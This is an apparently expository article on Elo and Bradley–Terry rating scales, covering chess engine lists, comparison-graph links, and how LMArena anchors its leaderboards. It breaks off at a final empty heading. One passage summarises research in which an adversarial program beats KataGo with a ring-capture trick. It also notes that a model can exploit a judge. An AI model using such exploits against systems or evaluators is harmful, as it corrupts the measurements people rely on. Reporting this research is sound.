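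The distortion also varies within a single list. Kaufman (2021), in *BayesianElo or Ordo ?*, asked what rating gap BayesElo would give for a 76% score that included 48% draws. Another tester tried it and got about 160 points, where ordinary scoring gives 200. Kaufman assumed that both programs would give 200 without any draws, but BayesElo's formulas give about 242 with the default parameter. Weaker engines draw less often, so CCRL's old setting tended to widen the gaps at the bottom of its list and narrow those at the top.

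BayesElo also squeezes ratings by starting from the assumption that all players are fairly close in strength, but this matters only in small samples. In Coulom's examples, a player who has won one game out of one leads by 82 points, and a player who has won ten out of ten leads by 338. In the test with 48% draws, the gap hardly changed between 1,000 and 10,000 games, so the starting assumption can't have caused the missing 40 points.

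### CCRL's recalculation in January 2024

In early 2024, CCRL was still using BayesElo's default values, although engines were drawing far more often than when Coulom set them in the mid-2000s. In *CCRL question re bayeselo* (2024), a TalkChess discussion, CCRL's testers looked for better values. One tester ran all the games of the slower main list through Ordo, which estimated the draw rate between equal opponents at 49.59%. Another tester, Gabor Szots, had BayesElo estimate its draw parameter from the same games and got 194, about twice the default. The first tester preferred this method to entering a new fixed value, which could also go out of date.

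CCRL recalculated all its lists with the estimated parameters and announced the change on 14 January. Four days later, Vanthoor, the developer of the engine Rustic, asked about a drop of some 120 points for many engines in the middle and lower parts of the blitz list. The drop seemed largest for the weakest engines. Vanthoor had expected the current version of Rustic to be rated 2170 and now expected 2050. Stockfish, at the top, seemed to have gained about 50 points. Banks answered with the announcement, in which CCRL explained that the range from the bottom engine to the top had widened and was now similar to Ordo's.

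Kaufman estimated that each rating's distance from 3000, or from a slightly higher level, had grown by somewhat more than 10%. A 14% stretch around 3000 would lower an engine from 2170 to 2054, close to Vanthoor's figure. It would also raise an engine at 3600 by 84 points, rather more than Stockfish seemed to have gained, so the stretch was probably uneven. An uneven stretch is plausible because the effect of the draw parameter depends on how often an engine draws.

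The lower engines had also risen by about 70 points shortly before, when CCRL removed games played at older time limits. An engine affected by both changes rose by 70 points and then fell by 120, though its developer had not changed it.

The new setting still used one draw parameter for the whole list. Michel objected that one value could not be right for engines of very different strength, because BayesElo's predicted draw rate depends only on the gap between opponents and not on their level. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, analysed 7.7 million human games and found that level does matter, with draws rising from 22% when the players' average rating was about 1800 to 40% when it was about 2400. For engines, Kaufman suggested a parameter of about 192 for those above 2700 or 2800 and 154 for a range that started at 2200. CCRL's change made the overall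 spread more realistic, but Kaufman still expected the gaps to be too small at the top and too large at the bottom.

The draw formula itself may also be wrong for engines. Laskos, in *Empirically Logistic ELO model better suited than Gaussi*, tested three engines at short time limits and rejected BayesElo's draw formula at the 0.1% level. The Davidson model, one of the formulas the tests did not reject, makes two draws equivalent to a win and a loss, as in ordinary scoring. Michel mentioned another remedy, letting the draw parameter rise with the opponents' average rating. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) develops such a model, in which the advantage of moving first also depends on the players' strength.

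### Time limits and openings

Ordo's treatment of draws has no such parameter, but the scores that go into it depend on the test conditions. For two engines of similar strength, the lead under ordinary scoring is approximately

$$\Delta \approx 347 \times (w - l)$$

where $w$ and $l$ are the shares of games that the stronger engine wins and loses. If it wins 20% and loses 10% at a short time limit, it leads by 35 points. With more time, both engines make fewer decisive mistakes. If half the wins and half the losses turn into draws, the lead falls to 17 points, although the same two programs are playing.

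Kaufman considers this a flaw of all current rating systems and believes that gaps shrink with longer time limits in both human and engine chess. This judgement comes from long experience, not a controlled test, and human data don't clearly support it. Sonas found that players with a 500-point lead scored 85% at standard time limits, 83% in rapid chess and 82% in blitz, so the favourites did best in the longest games. However, FIDE rates each kind of chess separately, and 500 points may not represent the same difference in skill on all three lists.

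Published engine lists provide only indirect evidence. In October 2021, Stockfish 12 was 43 points ahead of Stockfish 11 on CCRL's main list and 95 points ahead on CEGT's. A CCRL tester ran CCRL's games through Ordo to see whether the rating program explained the difference, but the lead grew only to 52. The remaining 43-point difference could reflect the test conditions, the choice of opponents and chance. The time limits were 40 moves in 15 minutes at CCRL and 40 in 20 at CEGT, so the list with the nominally longer limit showed the larger lead. However, the two groups' hardware may have reduced or even reversed the real difference in thinking time. Measuring the effect of the time limit would require the same engines to play the same openings at two time limits on the same machines.

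The choice of openings can change a rating gap just as much. To keep the match fair, testers usually have two engines play each opening twice, with the colours reversed. Strong engines mostly draw both games if the opening is balanced, and each wins with the better side if it is hopelessly lopsided. Both pairs of games end 1–1, so testers can't tell from them which engine is stronger. The most informative openings are between these extremes and leave the better side close to winning. A stronger engine may then win with the better side and draw with the worse one, scoring 1½–½.

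Suppose two engines play 100 pairs of games from balanced openings. The stronger engine wins 8 pairs by 1½–½, loses 2 by the same score and ties 90. It scores 51.5% and leads by about 10 rating points. The tester then switches to deliberately unbalanced openings, and the stronger engine wins 32 pairs, loses 8 and ties 60. It now scores 56% and leads by 42 rating points. Changing the openings for a whole rating list in this way would quadruple the gaps even though the engines had not improved, much as a change in users' prompts could alter the gaps on an AI leaderboard.

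Kaufman proposes discarding every tied pair before calculating the ratings. In the example, the stronger engine then has 65% of the remaining points with either set of openings, which gives it a lead of about 108 rating points both times. The leads match only because the stronger engine wins four decisive pairs for every one it loses with both sets of openings. Real engines may not keep that ratio when the openings change, so only tests could show how stable such ratings would be.

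 Real engines need not keep to that ratio when the openings change, so only tests could establish how steady such ratings would be.

The developers of Stockfish also analyse their tests in pairs of games. According to *Fishtest Mathematics*, they express the differences they want to detect in "normalized Elo", so that the expected length of a test no longer depends on the draw rate or the opening book. This measure is based on an engine's advantage in score divided by the random variation of the results. In the example with 100 pairs, it roughly doubles when the tester switches to unbalanced openings, while the ordinary lead quadruples. Normalized Elo therefore indicates how quickly a test will detect a difference, but it isn't a fixed unit of strength either.

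### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to anchor the scale to a fixed engine instead of a pool average. Each old edition of the list differs from the new scale by a single constant, which a reader can find by looking up the anchor's rating in that edition.

A stretched scale is harder to repair, because the amount of stretching varied from year to year. FIDE's increase applied one formula to the ratings of March 2024, and that formula doesn't convert older ratings correctly. To use games from 2016 to 2023, Milvang needed a correction that changed every month. It converts a 1500 rating from January 2016 to about 1666 on the new scale, and a 1500 rating from April 2023 to about 1717.

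The safest course is to keep time limits and openings fixed, as SSDF does with its slow tournament rate. But those conditions become less suitable as engines improve, and games at the top of the list increasingly end in draws. A list that changes its conditions can drop the old games, as CCRL did, but it then loses many of the results that linked its newer engines to its older ones. Mixing old and new games keeps those links but combines two different units. Discarding tied pairs would abandon the old scale entirely. Kaufman suggested shrinking the resulting rating gaps by some percentage so that they resemble human ones, but that percentage would also be a convention.

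A new draw parameter is easier to deal with, provided the list's maintainers have kept the games. They can recalculate every past edition with the new value, though the results will no longer match the ratings people quoted at the time. Estimating the parameter afresh for each edition will keep changing the rating unit slightly, while freezing it will eventually lead to another jump like the one in January 2024.

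Holding several well-known engines at their old ratings to avoid the jump can distort the gap between those engines and newer ones. In the 2021 discussion with Kaufman, the veteran chess programmer Ed Schröder ran CCRL's games through Ordo with four engines fixed at their BayesElo ratings, including Stockfish 11 at 3433. Stockfish 12, whose rating was not fixed, came out 87 points ahead of Stockfish 11. With no engines fixed, the same games gave a lead of 53 points. The old ratings had held Stockfish 11 about 34 points below the level its results implied in Ordo, which made Stockfish 12's improvement look larger by the same amount.

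## What happens when groups of rated systems are weakly linked

When a rating list drops old games, as CCRL did, it loses links between its engines. The comparison graph shows these links, with a point for each system and a line between any two that have played each other. If too many lines disappear, the pool splits into groups that have played no games against one another, and games within the groups can't show how the groups compare.

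### Ford's condition

Lester Ford showed in 1957 when a set of results determines the ratings. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes his condition using a graph with an arrow for every win. Finite ratings exist, and are unique apart from the usual constant, if and only if a path of arrows leads from every system to every other. Equivalently, however one divides the pool in two, each part must have at least one win over the other. A draw counts as half a win for each side, so it adds an arrow in both directions.

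Suppose A scores 64% against B, C scores 76% against D, and the two pairs never meet. A is then 100 points above B, and C is 200 above D. One solution is

$$R_A = 100,\quad R_B = 0,\quad R_C = 200 + c,\quad R_D = c$$

and $c$ can be anything. Every game took place inside one of the pairs, so $c$ cancels out of every term that the batch fit adds up. With $c = 1000$ the second pair is far stronger than the first, with $c = -1000$ it is far weaker, and both versions fit the results equally well. Each isolated group has its own missing constant, so an anchor in one group does nothing for the other.

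Now suppose that A and B play 100 games against C and D and win them all. The results clearly favour low values of $c$, but no finite value fits best, because every further reduction makes the 100 wins slightly more probable. The best-fitting gap between the groups is therefore infinite, though a single draw between them would make it finite.

### What rating programs do about isolation

Ordo does not rate a poorly connected file unless the user forces it to. In the discussion by drj4759 and michiguel, one user preferred not to force it, because then they could see which databases were poorly connected. Ballicora also wrote a companion program that prepares the games beforehand. According to *Ordoprep 0.8*, by michiguel and drj4759, this program can keep only the largest well-connected group or write each group's games to a separate file. Separate files preserve everything but give several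 lists with no common scale. Keeping only the largest group gives one sound list, though its readers can't tell which engines are missing.

BayesElo still produces a single list, because it adds invented draws to the real results. In 2008, Coulom and Muller argued in *more on engine testing* over whether these draws hide the gap between weakly linked groups. Coulom simulated two groups of 100 players, with many games inside each group and 100 games between the groups. One group won all 100 of those games, so the results fail Ford's condition without the invented draws, but BayesElo put the groups about 830 points apart.

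The figure depends almost entirely on the invented draws, because the real games showed only that the gap was large. The program gives each player about two invented draws and spreads them evenly over that player's games. Each player had 199 games, only one of them against the other group, so about one invented draw fell between the groups. By BayesElo's formulas, 100 wins and one draw correspond to a gap of about 830 points. With two draws, the gap would have been about 720.

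BayesElo's default method also gave each player a margin of error of just 47 points, because it treats the opponents' ratings as exact. When Coulom used a slower method that accounts for uncertainty in the link between the groups, the margin rose to 154. Coulom pointed out that even this was too simple, because after such one-sided results the margin should be much wider in one direction than the other.

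Muller's second example exposed a more serious fault. Two engines each play the same 1,000 opponents once, and those opponents play nobody else. One engine scores 990 points and the other 10, which should put them well over 1,200 rating points apart. But each opponent has only two games, so its invented draws are all against the two engines, and these draws add up over 1,000 opponents. Muller calculated that the gap would shrink to about 400 rating points, and Coulom agreed that the program's assumption was wrong in this case. Coulom offered to add an option that would connect everybody to an imaginary player instead, although such a player had not improved predictions in earlier tests on real tournament data.

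The invented draws also make BayesElo pull ratings closer together in small samples. In one example from the discussion with Kaufman, four players played nine games, and only draws kept the ratings finite. The gap between the top and bottom players was 667 points in Ordo and 249 in BayesElo.

An experimental version of Ordo let users state their assumptions about such links openly. In *Ordo's experimental approach*, Ballicora explained that the user enters the expected difference between two versions of an engine and the uncertainty of that guess. In an example from a computer tournament, four guesses connected five versions of Stockfish. Each guess was that the newer version was no stronger than the older one, with an uncertainty of 20 points for three of the links and 50 for the fourth. Komodo had been completely rewritten, so Ballicora entered an uncertainty of 1,000 points, which left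 its old and new versions almost disconnected. One critic objected that a new version is almost always stronger than the last, so the errors in these guesses would tend to be in the same direction.

### How errors add up along a chain

A pool can satisfy Ford's condition and still have links too weak to be useful. For $n$ decisive games between two systems, where the first has an expected score of $E$, the standard error of the rating difference is roughly

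$$\frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,E(1-E)}}$$

With 1,000 games between equals, this comes to 11 points. (Draws would make it somewhat smaller.)

If A and C have each played B but not each other, the variance of the estimated rating difference between A and C is the sum of the variances (squared standard errors) of the two links. A link of 1,000 games has a standard error of 11 points, so a chain of ten such links has a standard error of $11 \times \sqrt{10}$, or about 35 points. The uncertainties of the four Stockfish guesses combine in the same way to 61 points, if their errors are independent.

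Separate routes between the same two systems reduce the error. If the routes have standard errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the combined value is given by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}$$

A second chain of ten links would reduce the 35 points to 25. A direct match of 1,000 games between the two ends, if they are about equally strong, would instead reduce the 35 points to 10.5, because it measures the difference between them far more precisely than the 10,000 games in the original chain.

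Electrical resistance follows the same two rules. It adds up along a chain of wires and falls when current has parallel paths. Mathematicians use this analogy in proofs, treating each link as a wire that conducts better the more games it contains and calculating the network's resistance between any two points. Han and colleagues prove that the error in a rating difference is limited by this resistance plus a term for the worst bottleneck anywhere in the graph. Adding a wire never raises the resistance between two points, and likewise an extra match cannot make any rating difference less certain if the Bradley–Terry model is right.

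More games reduce random error but not systematic error. If every link overstates the newer system's lead by 5 points, the last system in the chain of ten links is rated 50 points too high. Playing 100 times as many games would cut the random error from 35 points to 3.5 but leave the 50-point error unchanged.

Long chains are tempting because distant opponents provide little information. Suppose a tester has 1,000 decisive games to measure a gap of 800 points, and engines of every intermediate strength are available:

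| Links in the chain | Games per link | Gap per link | Standard error of the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 55 |
| 2 | 500 | 400 | 38 |
| 4 | 250 | 200 | 51 |
| 8 | 125 | 100 | 92 |

One intermediate engine helps, but seven make the result much worse than a direct match.

In *best way to determine elos of a group*, Shawul ran into both problems while rating successive neural networks from one training run. The first network soon became useless as an opponent. Ratings based on its few lucky results put the 800th network 67 points below the 600th, but when those two played each other, the 800th came out 159 points stronger.

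Playing each network only against the previous one made ratings less certain the further a network was from the anchor. Another tester, Kai Laskos, showed this with a series of 26 entrants in which each played 200 games against the next. Ordo gave a margin of error of 47 points for the first entrant after the anchor and 238 for the last. Laskos then made every fifth entrant a local anchor, gave it 800 games against the previous local anchor, and matched the other entrants only against the nearest local anchor below them. This took 8,000 games instead of 5,000 and cut the last entrant's margin to 52 points.

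### The same number of votes on two graphs

Yang and Ma (2026) used real votes about language models to test how much links matter in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*. They took the 30 models with the most comparisons in a public dataset from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, and discarded ties. In each of 200 trials, they set aside 20% of the votes to calculate reference ratings. They then drew two samples from the rest with equal numbers of comparisons, in which every model also appeared equally often.

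Both samples began with 150 comparisons, which paired each model with ten random opponents. For the first, the researchers split the models into ten groups of three and drew all further comparisons from within the groups. For the second, they kept pairing models at random across the whole pool. Each sample ended with 1,650 comparisons, or 110 per model.

The largest error in any model's rating, relative to the reference, was smaller with the random sample. This was true of both the usual batch fit and Rank Centrality, which calculates ratings from a random walk between the models. Yang and Ma describe the two graphs by their algebraic connectivity, which is zero for a graph in separate pieces and grows as its bottlenecks widen. At 1,650 comparisons, the median connectivity was 7.973 for the grouped sample and 95.006 for the random one. They prove an upper limit on the largest error that is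 inversely proportional to the square root of the connectivity, apart from some slowly changing factors. This makes the limit about 3.5 times as high for the grouped sample.

In the grouped sample, three models had only about 28 comparisons with the rest of the pool. If all the models are about equally good, the resistance rules give a standard error of roughly 66 rating points for the position of those three relative to the others. With random pairing, the same three would have around 307 outside comparisons and a standard error of about 20 points. The two samples would look equally reliable on a leaderboard that counts only the votes per model.

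Yang and Ma's guarantee still holds when somebody chooses further comparisons after seeing the first results, even to spoil the ratings, provided that the original graph was well enough connected and the new comparisons follow the same Bradley–Terry model. A list keeper can therefore use provisional ratings to schedule informative matches. But the reference ratings in the replay came from the same body of votes, so the experiment measured sampling error, not whether voters preferred the better answers.

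### Pools that are connected but closed

The proofs assume that a single rating predicts a system's results against everyone, which is doubtful when nearly all its opponents are closely related to it. In the July 2018 thread *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday*, a tester compared two versions of the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero. The newer version appeared to have gained 270 points in games between Leela versions, but it was only 50 to 60 points better against conventional engines. Each version had played just 200 games against the conventional engines, so the smaller figure could be wrong by about 70 points, but that is far too little to explain the difference. Another user in the thread reported networks that had lost points in self-play but did well against other engines.

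One explanation for exaggerated gains is that an advantage counts for more between similar players, and two versions of one engine are very similar. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, illustrated this with steps in space. Two steps along a line take a player two units from the start. If the steps can go along either of two perpendicular axes, the average distance is 1.80 units, and with three axes it is 1.71. Programs that differ mainly in speed move along a single line, while people differ in more ways.

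Three months before SSDF's 100-point correction, Tomic concluded that subtracting points was the wrong fix, because the top programs' ratings were too high relative to human ratings and the bottom programs' were too low. Tomic suggested replacing the 400 in the rating formula with a number between 200 and 300, chosen using games against people at both ends of the list. With 300, a score of 76% would mean a lead of 150 points instead of 200.

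Self-play can also understate an improvement. A participant in cdani's discussion *Issue with self play testing* pointed out that related versions share gaps in their knowledge. If neither version can exploit a weakness, fixing it gains no points until the engine plays an opponent that can. Because self-play can err in either direction, no fixed discount can convert self-play gains into gains against other engines.

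Even the order of the versions may depend on the opponents. *An old dilemma*, by Rebel and flok, discusses a test by the developer of the engine ProDeo. In a tournament among four versions, ProDeo 2.0 came first with 54.3% and version 1.86 scored 48.2%. Against an outside engine of similar strength, version 1.86 scored 56.3% and version 2.0 scored 55.1%. The reversal is weak evidence, because 1.2 percentage points are worth only about eight rating points, and it takes something like 10,000 games per version to distinguish that from luck. The more interesting result is that version 2.0's tournament lead of about 43 rating points disappeared against the outside engine.

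Developers still rely on self-play because measuring the difference between two versions through a third engine takes about four times as many games as a direct match. Each version plays only half the games, and the errors from both halves add up.

### The case of KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its developers rate its successive networks by having them play one another. In 2022 and 2023, researchers led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained another program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it plays Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it.

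The program gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it can no longer save the group. Human experts learned the trick from the recorded games and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

If the program entered the pool with only its games against KataGo, a rating list would wrongly put it at the top, because a score of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. An amateur who then entered by beating the program would be placed even higher. Both ratings would satisfy Ford's condition as long as each side had won at least one game, and both could have small margins of error.

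KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such ring-shaped groups to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, tested this defence and two others. The second defence alternated for several rounds between training KataGo against an adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different type. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

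KataGo's high rating accurately predicted its results against the opponents in its pool, but it could not reveal a weakness that none of them had learned to exploit. Two language models in a preference comparison don't act on each other, so a model can't exploit its opponent in this way, though it can exploit the judge.

### Cycles

The amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. Such a cycle is the simplest case of non-transitivity. Ratings can't express it, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. In the Bradley–Terry model the three leads around any triangle must add up to zero:

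$$(R_A - R_B) + (R_B - R_C) + (R_C - R_A) = 0$$

Suppose system A scores 70% against B, B scores 70% against C, and C scores 70% against A. Each result corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so the leads add up to 441 around the loop, whereas the differences between any three ratings must add up to zero. If all pairs have played equally often, the best fit gives all three systems the same rating and predicts 50% in every match. More games would shrink the margins of error without improving the predictions.

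If some pairs have played more games than others, the ranking depends on which pairs played more. With nine times as many games between A and B as between the other pairs, A finishes 122 points above B and 61 above C, although C wins 70% of its games against A. If the extra games are between C and A instead, C finishes 122 points above A. A has moved 183 points relative to C, although every pair's percentage score is unchanged.

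*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) describes cycles as a central problem when judges compare language models. It also mentions inconsistent ties, where A ties with B and B with C, but A and C do not tie. These ties need not be a serious problem for ratings, because three ordinary ratings can describe them. If A is rated 30 points above B, and B 30 points above C, a judge may miss both of those differences but notice the 60 points between A and C.

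Full cycles can appear even when every judge is consistent. If one judge ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Different kinds of prompts can also produce cycles, since a model may be better than another at code but worse at poetry. In a reward model's training data, each prompt may even form its own pool.

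### Keeping a pool connected and open

An archive of old games preserves the links between old systems, but new systems must play games of their own to be linked to them. The best old opponents are frozen systems that testers can still run, because a new entrant can play them directly instead of depending on a long chain of links. When the pool becomes much stronger than these anchors, testers can add a newer anchor and have it play many games against the previous one, as Laskos did. A leaderboard that can no longer run its retired models cannot link new systems this way.

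When the ratings of two groups have drifted apart, extra games within either group barely improve the estimate of the gap between them. Measuring that gap to a standard error of 20 points takes about 300 decisive games between equally strong systems, or about 900 if the opponents are 400 points apart. Dividing these games among several pairs is better, because a single pair may have an unusual matchup that repetition won't correct.

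Ordo can report how varied each system's opponents are. If $f_i$ is the share of its games that a system played against opponent $i$, then drj4759 and michiguel give the measure as

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i f_i \log f_i\right)$$

The formula gives 10 for a system that divides its games equally among ten opponents. In Yang and Ma's grouped sample, a typical model had 50 comparisons with each of two partners and one with each of ten others, which gives about 3. But the formula doesn't account for similarity between opponents, so ten versions of one engine count as ten different opponents.

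Peeler, in *Self testing vs Gauntlets*, recommends using self-play only to decide whether a change helps, then measuring the size of the gain against 10 to 15 other engines, about half weaker and half stronger. List keepers can check whether ratings depend on related engines by leaving out one family of opponents at a time and repeating the fit. If the remaining ratings move by more than chance would explain, the list should report results against different families separately.

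Ordinary opponents, however varied, would probably not have found KataGo's weakness, which was discovered by a program trained to find it. Including such a program in the main pool would distort the ratings of every system it played. Its score against the leading system is more useful when listed separately, beside that system's rating.

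## How leaderboards based on human votes keep their scale

Arena, a leaderboard first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, rates language models by human votes. A visitor to its website types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site names the models only after the vote, according to its founders' paper, *Chatbot Arena*. Keeping the scale steady is harder than in chess because voters choose their own prompts and most older models no longer appear in new comparisons.

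### From a vote to a score

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), before calculating ratings Arena discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, most copies of the most common prompts, and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. In July 2025, the discarded copies accounted for about 10% of all votes, and conversations in which users tried to identify the model accounted for less than 4%. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the remaining votes at once, counting a tie as half a win for each side. An extension by LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, also corrects for the length and formatting of the answers.

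Arena began with incremental Elo ratings. On the first leaderboard, published in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), vicuna-13b led with a rating of 1169. The ratings varied considerably with the order of the votes, so LMSYS began combining the results from 1,000 random orders. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS explained in an update to *Chatbot Arena* that most language models stay the same after release and that Arena had a record of every vote, so it didn't need a rule that tracks changes.

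Companies can change the model behind an online service without notice, which would break the assumption that models stay the same. LMSYS, which had been counting two versions of GPT-4 as one model, therefore began to rate dated versions separately where it could, much as engine lists do.

### What sets the zero point

Under the incremental rule, every model started at a rating of 1000, and the average stayed there. Vicuna-13b's rating of 1169 therefore meant that it was 169 points above the average of a small pool.

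The Bradley–Terry code worked differently. In an early copy stored on Hugging Face, the program multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1000, then shifts the whole list so that LLaMA-13B, a model that Meta released in early 2023, has exactly 800. The shift cancels the 1000, which leaves

$$S_i = 800 + 400\,(\beta_i - \beta_{\text{LLaMA-13B}})$$

where $\beta_i$ is the fitted value for model $i$. The program scales these values so that a difference of 1 means odds of 10 to 1, and 100 points therefore still correspond to a 64% score, as in chess.

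If the file of votes doesn't include LLaMA-13B, the program skips the shift and the average stays at 1000. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, a tutorial by bryanyzhu (2024), reproduces a later version of the function, copied from Arena's public notebook. That version has no anchor model, so only the constant 1000 sets the level. The official board may still have had an anchor, because a notebook for outsiders may leave out the last step. A few months earlier, though, one of the maintainers had told eduagarcia, in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, that the official board used the same data and settings as the public script, and had attributed the small remaining differences to numerical error.

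Arena has since replaced that code with a package called Arena-Rank, which LMArena described as the code behind all of its leaderboards. The example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* uses votes released in July 2025 and sets no anchor. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1124 in the example and 1462 on a public board that LMArena displayed in October 2025. A March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o scored 1078 in the example and 1448 on the board.

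The two models' ratings differ by 338 and 370 points between the lists. Different votes and the correction for style could explain the 32-point difference between those figures, but hardly a rise of more than 300 points in both. Arena most likely adds a constant to the ratings after the fit. Neither the package's example nor Arena's published policy specifies that constant or a model used to set it, so it is unclear whether LLaMA-13B or a later model anchors the scale today. An outsider with the votes can reproduce the gaps between models but not the published ratings.

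Even a model as weak as LLaMA-13B works as an anchor, because an error in its estimated position shifts all the other scores equally. Scores are harder to compare between editions of the leaderboard. LLaMA-13B is linked to current models through a chain of older ones, and if new votes or new filters change the estimated gap between two models in that chain, every score at the top moves.

### Retired models and changing prompts

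*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how many models still take part in Arena's comparisons. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models Arena rates. Arena's code listed 47 of 243 public models as retired, but the paper found that 205 had practically stopped appearing. This was true of 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of those whose weights anyone can download. The downloadable models would make the best long-term anchors, because Arena could run them unchanged for as long as it liked.

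Retirement matters mostly because voters' prompts have changed. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. (A caption in the same paper gives a somewhat larger change, with English falling from over 80% to nearly 50%.) Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025. A model that retired in 2023 was therefore rated mostly on English prompts, while its successors were rated on a different mixture.

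To test how this can affect a ranking, the researchers simulated four models, A to D, and two types of task. Each model's chances of winning depended on the task. B, for example, beat D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. The simulation had 2,000 battles, mostly on the first type of task in the early phase and increasingly on the second type later. In one version, all four models remained throughout. In the other, D was removed after the first phase, and the ranking changed, placing A and D too low and B and C too high. Another simulation, with seven models, left out many possible pairings, and its ranking misplaced four models, a problem related to Ford's condition. The researchers did not show that Arena's own comparison graph had ever split.

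These simulations show that retiring systems can reorder a leaderboard, but the researchers chose the win rates, and a swing from 90% to 20% is extreme. The simulations don't estimate how far off Arena's real scores are.

One case comes close to testing whether the scale holds over time. When LMSYS separated the two versions of GPT-4 in December 2023, the March version was rated 1201 and its June replacement 1152, a gap that surprised LMSYS. The March version had left Arena at the end of June. LMSYS thought voters might prefer it, but also that the prompts or voters might have changed since, or that it might have benefited from never being compared with the models that arrived after July. LMSYS put it back into battles and, after 1,000 new votes, found the results still robust. A thousand votes leave a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so this rules out a large error for one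 model over about five months, but not larger errors over several years.

Arena replied with a list of factual objections, mostly to the paper's figures on private testing and open models. It promised to mark retired models clearly, and its current policy refers to a public list of them. The reply didn't address the paper's simulation of model retirement. However, Arena keeps the old battles in its calculation, and noted in August 2025 that they still help to measure the remaining models.

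### What reweighting repairs

Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to battles between models that are paired more often. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that the scores therefore "remain unbiased" however Arena sets each model's chance of appearing. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), makes the same claim.

Giving each pair of systems the same total weight works well when some pairs have more battles than others. Singh and colleagues found that some models from Google and OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often for the users' benefit. In the cycle of three systems described earlier, where extra games for one pair changed the order, equal weighting gives all three the same rating. It also widens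 the margin of error, as Arena acknowledged when it introduced the method, because the rarer battles have more influence.

Reweighting can't supply missing votes. Suppose voters submit only puzzles in the first half of a year and only coding tasks in the second, and each pair of models meets 100 times in each half. B beats D 90% of the time on puzzles and 20% on code, as in the simulation. A beats D 60% of the time on both, and A and B split their battles evenly. If all three models take part all year, the fit puts A about 12 points ahead of B.

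If D retires at mid-year, B never faces it on coding tasks. B then finishes 44 points ahead of A, although the two tied 100–100 against each other. Giving the three pairs equal weight makes the error worse. It doesn't change B's 90% win rate against D, and it counts each battle against D double because those battles are now half as common as the ones between A and B. B's lead grows to 77 points.

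Arena's claim is therefore correct if each model's chance of beating another is the same on all prompts and at all times. If that chance varies with the prompt, Arena could also weight the votes by language or type of task, and its separate leaderboards for categories such as coding already help. But this works only if the retired model has some votes for each language or type of task. If it has never answered a coding prompt, Arena would have to bring it back to rate it on code.

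### Agent Arena's new anchor

In June 2026 Arena opened Agent Arena, a leaderboard for models that carry out longer jobs such as writing software or researching a report. According to Arena, it assigns a model to each session at random and measures signals from the session, rather than relying on votes between two answers. Some signals are human judgements, such as whether the user marks the task as a success, praises or complains about the work, or accepts a correction. Others, such as failed commands, come from the computer the agent works on.

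Arena calculates a score for each signal by comparing a model's sessions with a baseline, typically an equal mixture of all the models, and then averages the signals. In simplified form, the score of model $m$ on one signal is

$$\text{score}_m = \bar{Y}_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \bar{Y}_j$$

where $\bar{Y}_m$ is the average outcome of its sessions and $M$ is the number of models. If three models succeed in 60%, 65% and 70% of sessions, their scores are −5, 0 and +5 percentage points. When a fourth arrives with 85%, the average rises to 70% and the old scores fall to −10, −5 and 0. Ordo's default setting has the same effect on chess engines. The score of +6.35% that Arena (2026) displayed for GPT 5.5 in August could thus have fallen simply because better models joined.

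On 18 November 2026, Arena anchored the scores to a set of established models, so that a model no longer loses points when the field's average rises. The announcement, which Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, doesn't name these models. Users can still switch to the raw signal scores. If the three old models in the example were the anchors, they would keep −5, 0 and +5, and the newcomer would enter at +20.

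Session signals such as a 70% success rate are meaningful without an opponent, unlike Bradley–Terry scores from pairwise votes. Arena still needs a comparison because success rates fall when users bring harder jobs. If the anchor models continue to receive a random share of the sessions, they face the same harder jobs, and subtracting their average success rate removes at least the part of the fall that all models share. A retired anchor can't provide this correction because it receives no new sessions.

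An anchor also cannot keep the meaning of a signal fixed. On 30 September, Arena changed its measure of how well models respond to correction to also give credit for getting a task right the first time. On 12 October, it stopped measuring how long agents took to recover from failed commands and began counting the failures themselves. In November, it dropped the signal for calling tools that don't exist, because leading models rarely did so any more. For the first two changes, Arena promised to recalculate past scores, which is the only way to compare them with new ones.

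### An anchor that is also the only opponent

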